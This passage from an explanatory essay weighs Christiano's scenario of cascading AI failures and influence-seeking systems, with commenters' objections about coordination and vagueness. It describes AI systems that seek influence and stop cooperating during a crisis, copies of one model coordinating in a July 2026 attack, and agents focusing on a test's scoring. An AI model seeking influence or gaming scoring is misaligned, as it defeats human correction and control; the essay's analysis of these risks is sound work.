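which is 20 when $R$ is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.9. If $R$ is above 1, the failures can keep spreading until somebody disconnects the systems or few are left to fail. Companies could raise $R$ without noticing, simply by letting their systems act on one another's outputs.

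The second part of Christiano's argument concerns systems that seek influence. Training favours systems that perform well, and an influence-seeking system would perform well as long as that was the best way to gain influence. If such systems became common, they might stop cooperating during a crisis because they expected to control more after a catastrophe than before it. People trying to restore order would then have to deal with systems working against them as well as systems that had malfunctioned.

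The recoveries of 2020 count against the first part, at least for systems like those of the time. That spring's failures did not set off further ones, so $R$ was close to zero. A bad grocery prediction, for example, did not affect the French electricity forecasts. Shoppers could still see which shelves were empty, and doctors could still diagnose sepsis without an alert. This might not hold if AI agents ordered the groceries, drove the lorries and scheduled the power stations, each relying on what the others reported.

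The same recoveries provide no evidence about the second part, because none of the models that failed in 2020 could have tried to gain anything from the crisis. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is slightly more relevant, because most of the agents that joined it were copies of one model. But they seem to have focused mainly on the test's scoring rather than on gaining influence, and people outside the test still had working systems they could use to stop them.

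Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, raised two objections in the comments on Christiano's article. The first is that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they would have reason to restrain one another. He compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup at once. The world might not recover from such an event, but one is unlikely unless the leaders can coordinate.

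Wei Dai replied that it could happen without much coordination, as when many military commanders seized power around the same time in China's warlord era. AI systems might also act because they expected people to take their influence away later. Ngo answered that coordination would be difficult for systems about as powerful as today's companies, and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries. The July attack suggests that copies of one model can organise themselves more easily than separate companies can, although OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some cases.

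Ngo also objects that the story is too vague. It doesn't specify which systems would have to fail, or what would make a shock impossible to recover from. This vagueness is a serious weakness in a prediction, since almost any large accident could seem to fit the story's opening. Ngo said that rereading the story had made him less confident in the scenario. Tobias Baumann, also in the comments, doubted that AI would make things worse at all, because companies and officials already seek influence and societies usually keep them in check to some degree.

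Christiano did not think the catastrophe was the most likely outcome. He expected people would probably get AI systems to try to do what their users want, at least well enough to avoid disaster. Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought people with fairly well-behaved AI would quickly use it to build better-behaved AI and undo much of the earlier damage. The limit on human staff would then no longer apply, because other AI systems could take over from the ones that had failed. But the replacements would have to be different enough from the failed systems to keep working, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that buying them from another company would not guarantee this.
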